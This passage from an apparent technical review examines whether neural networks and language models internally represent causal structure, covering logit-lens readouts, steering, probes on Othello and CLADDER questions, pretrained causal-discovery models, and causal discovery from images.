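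The five recoveries show that a simple readout can miss information that is there. The five remaining failures are harder to interpret. Three concern the colours of objects, where the trained network had the right colour among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. The control did at least as well, because there are so few colours. Without the control, Nadaf would have counted six false successes, one per model. But when guessing scores that high, failing to beat the control isn't informative either.

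The readouts also came from activations before steering. Successful steering shows that the model can produce the answer once the vector is added, but the answer may not have been in the activations before then. In one version of Mistral, the logit lens found object colours 1% of the time before steering and 92% afterwards.

Differences in scoring may also explain part of the gap. On most tasks, steering counted as successful if the right answer appeared anywhere in the first few tokens, while the lens was scored only on the very next token. For capitals, steering one version of Llama reached 88% accuracy, but the lens's accuracy was at most 8% at any layer, even after steering. At the last layer, the lens is the same calculation as the model's own next-token prediction, so the steered model was probably giving the capital a token or two later.

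### What the test needs

Training a graph decoder takes many belief states, each paired with a known true graph, which in practice requires a simulator. Researchers also have to agree on the variables in advance, because each row and column of the adjacency matrix stands for one of them. Finally, the graphs have to vary within one family. The networks that Lade and colleagues studied each learned a single system, so a decoder could memorize that system's graph and ignore the belief state.

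**Hidden common causes.** Suppose chronic pain reduces both exercise and health, and nobody records it. Exercise and health are then correlated in passive records even if neither affects the other. A decoder trained only on systems without hidden causes has learned to represent such a correlation with an arrow, and its matrix has no row for pain.

*FoundCause* adds a second matrix for pairs of variables that share a hidden cause. Although the network trains on the correct labels, its F1 score for these pairs is only 0.30 on systems from its own generator and 0.09 on benchmark datasets with 15% of the variables hidden at random. FCI, a conventional method designed for hidden causes, scores 0.20 and 0.06 on the same two tests. A decoder may therefore fail to find hidden causes in a belief state because current methods can barely find them in the data.

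**Decoding can fail because the network divides up a variable differently from the probe's labels.** The best-known example is a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) tried to decode whether each square was black, white or empty, and found that nonlinear probes worked well and linear ones poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Getting from "mine" to "black" requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two with a weighted sum, just as it can't read the harder planted code. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes scored about 75% at every layer with the black/white labels and up to 99.5% with the mine/yours labels.

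Garg repeated the comparison and got 74.5% and 98.6%. A decoder that used only the record of who had placed each disc, and ignored all later captures, scored about 80%. With the old labels, the linear probe therefore did worse than a method that used no information from inside the network.

The problem is worse for causal graphs, because a change of variables can change the arrows. In the exercise example, health follows H := −2A + E + U₃. If a network instead tracks health relative to age, as R = H + 2A, then R = E + U₃ and the arrow from age disappears. In a second system, age has no direct effect on health, so H := E + U₃. There, R = 2A + E + U₃, which has an arrow from age. In a third system, with H := −A + E + U₃, both H and R have the arrow. The second and third systems therefore have the same arrows in the network's variables. If the vector records only which of those variables are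 joined, no decoder can determine from it whether age affects H in these two systems. The decoder would score badly even though the network had a correct graph of its own variables.

**Synthetic training and real data.** Ke and colleagues concluded in *Learning to Induce Causal Structure* that a model trained only on synthetic systems generalizes to data from other distributions. Montagna and colleagues tested this with two-variable systems. A model trained on one type of mechanism, such as linear effects, and tested on another identified the causal direction no better than chance. Training on a mixture of types reduced the error rate on linear and nonlinear systems from about 50% to about 20%. The mixture helps because it includes the types used in the test, so researchers still have to know roughly which types to include.

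Newer models train on much broader mixtures. *DAG-FM* (2026) reports outperforming its competitors under four kinds of shift, including new mechanisms and new noise distributions. On 14 real and semi-synthetic datasets, *FoundCause* averages an F1 of 0.531, slightly above the best conventional method's 0.516. On 102 real pairs of variables with a known causal direction, it identifies the direction correctly in 76.5% of cases, compared with 54.9% for AVICI and 50.0% for Arrow, two other pretrained models.

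These models read the data directly, whereas a graph decoder reads an encoder's representation of the data. When the decoder is moved from synthetic to real systems, the encoder may also represent the real data in a way that was absent from the decoder's training. A low score wouldn't show whether the encoder or the decoder had failed, and for most real systems there is no true graph to score against.

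### Language models and causal direction

Questions in plain language relax some of these requirements. The text names the variables and states the evidence, so researchers know the right answer without simulating any records. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used yes-or-no questions from CLADDER, a benchmark of short causal stories. They focused on 80 items whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. On each item, they compared the model's written answer with the answer a linear probe decoded from its activations at the last token of the prompt. They trained the probe and chose its layer using only items that agree with common sense.

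Across eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe was right at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. The correct answer was "yes" for 47.5% of the questions, so always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 30 to 36 points lower than probes trained on the correct labels.

The probe could still be detecting the wording. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label in this main test is partly confounded with the format of the question, so they base their claim on a more controlled set of six families, with 24 items each, that separate a direct effect from a common cause and from mere correlation. Two of the families have matching observational wording and differ only in what the prompt says about interventions. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the probe was right on every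 item, which is much better evidence that it had found something about causation. But the model's answers were also right on every item, so the gap between what the probe decodes and what the model answers in the main test is absent from the set designed to remove the confound.

Other results suggest that the probe depends on phrasing. When Ding and Zhang transferred it between question templates, its average accuracy was 67.2%. When they left both matched families out of training, it scored 8.3% on the family with a direct effect, far below chance. A probe can score below chance if it relies on a cue that reverses on the new items. For example, in Garg's tests on true and false statements, a classifier that saw only the wording was trained on "larger than" statements and then got every "smaller than" statement wrong.

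Garg's classifier, which uses only wording, would be a useful control here. Without access to the language model, it matched published probes for a user's age, gender, education and economic status, with 92% to 98% accuracy. If a similar classifier, trained on the common-sense items, scored near 97% on the other 80 items, we could explain the probe's result without causal structure.

Ding and Zhang also changed the answer format. When one 7-billion-parameter model had to choose between two arrows, it was right 98.8% of the time on items where its yes-or-no answers were mostly wrong. But in a story where smoking prevents cancer, the arrow still runs from smoking to cancer. A model could choose that arrow from common sense and ignore the story, so the score doesn't show that the model had taken in the unusual evidence.

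The study also decodes only one yes-or-no label per item, about a single pair of variables, rather than a whole graph. The prompt supplies the evidence in words, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can infer structure from data.

### Causal graphs from images

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, start from pictures of physical scenes, such as rows of dominoes and sets of gears. They train the system without true graphs, but they tell it what the variables are. They give it a numerical value for every variable in each ordinary training image, and the target of each intervention with the value it reached. They also assume no hidden common causes.

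An encoder learns to read the variables from an image, and the researchers use the known intervention values to correct its scale. Independence tests on the readings from many images then suggest which variables are connected, and interventions settle the directions. The table gives the number of wrong arrows (structural Hamming distance) for this method and for two earlier ones that learn causal variables from images:

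| Task | Ding and colleagues | CausalVAE | ILCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes, seven-variable SCM | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Dominoes, simulated contact | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Picking and placing | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Balance | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Gears | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Spring | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Seesaw | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| CausalWorld (robot arm) | 4 | 11 | 16 |

The method made no errors on two tasks and the fewest errors on six of the eight. But it made six errors on the balance task, which has five variables and so ten pairs. It therefore got more than half of the pairs wrong, even though the variables were labelled.

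A separate domino experiment isolated the effect of intervening. With 1,800 or 3,600 extra records from interventions, the method recovered the true graph in all three runs. With the same number of extra passive records, it could not determine the direction of six arrows. Choosing the most useful interventions did not reduce the number of records needed compared with intervening on each variable in turn.

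This method finds a causal graph without graph labels, but it doesn't test whether a network holds one. The encoder estimates the state of a scene from an image, and one settled scene can't show how its variables affect each other. The graph can be found only by running independence tests on the encoder's outputs across many images, and those tests run outside the network.
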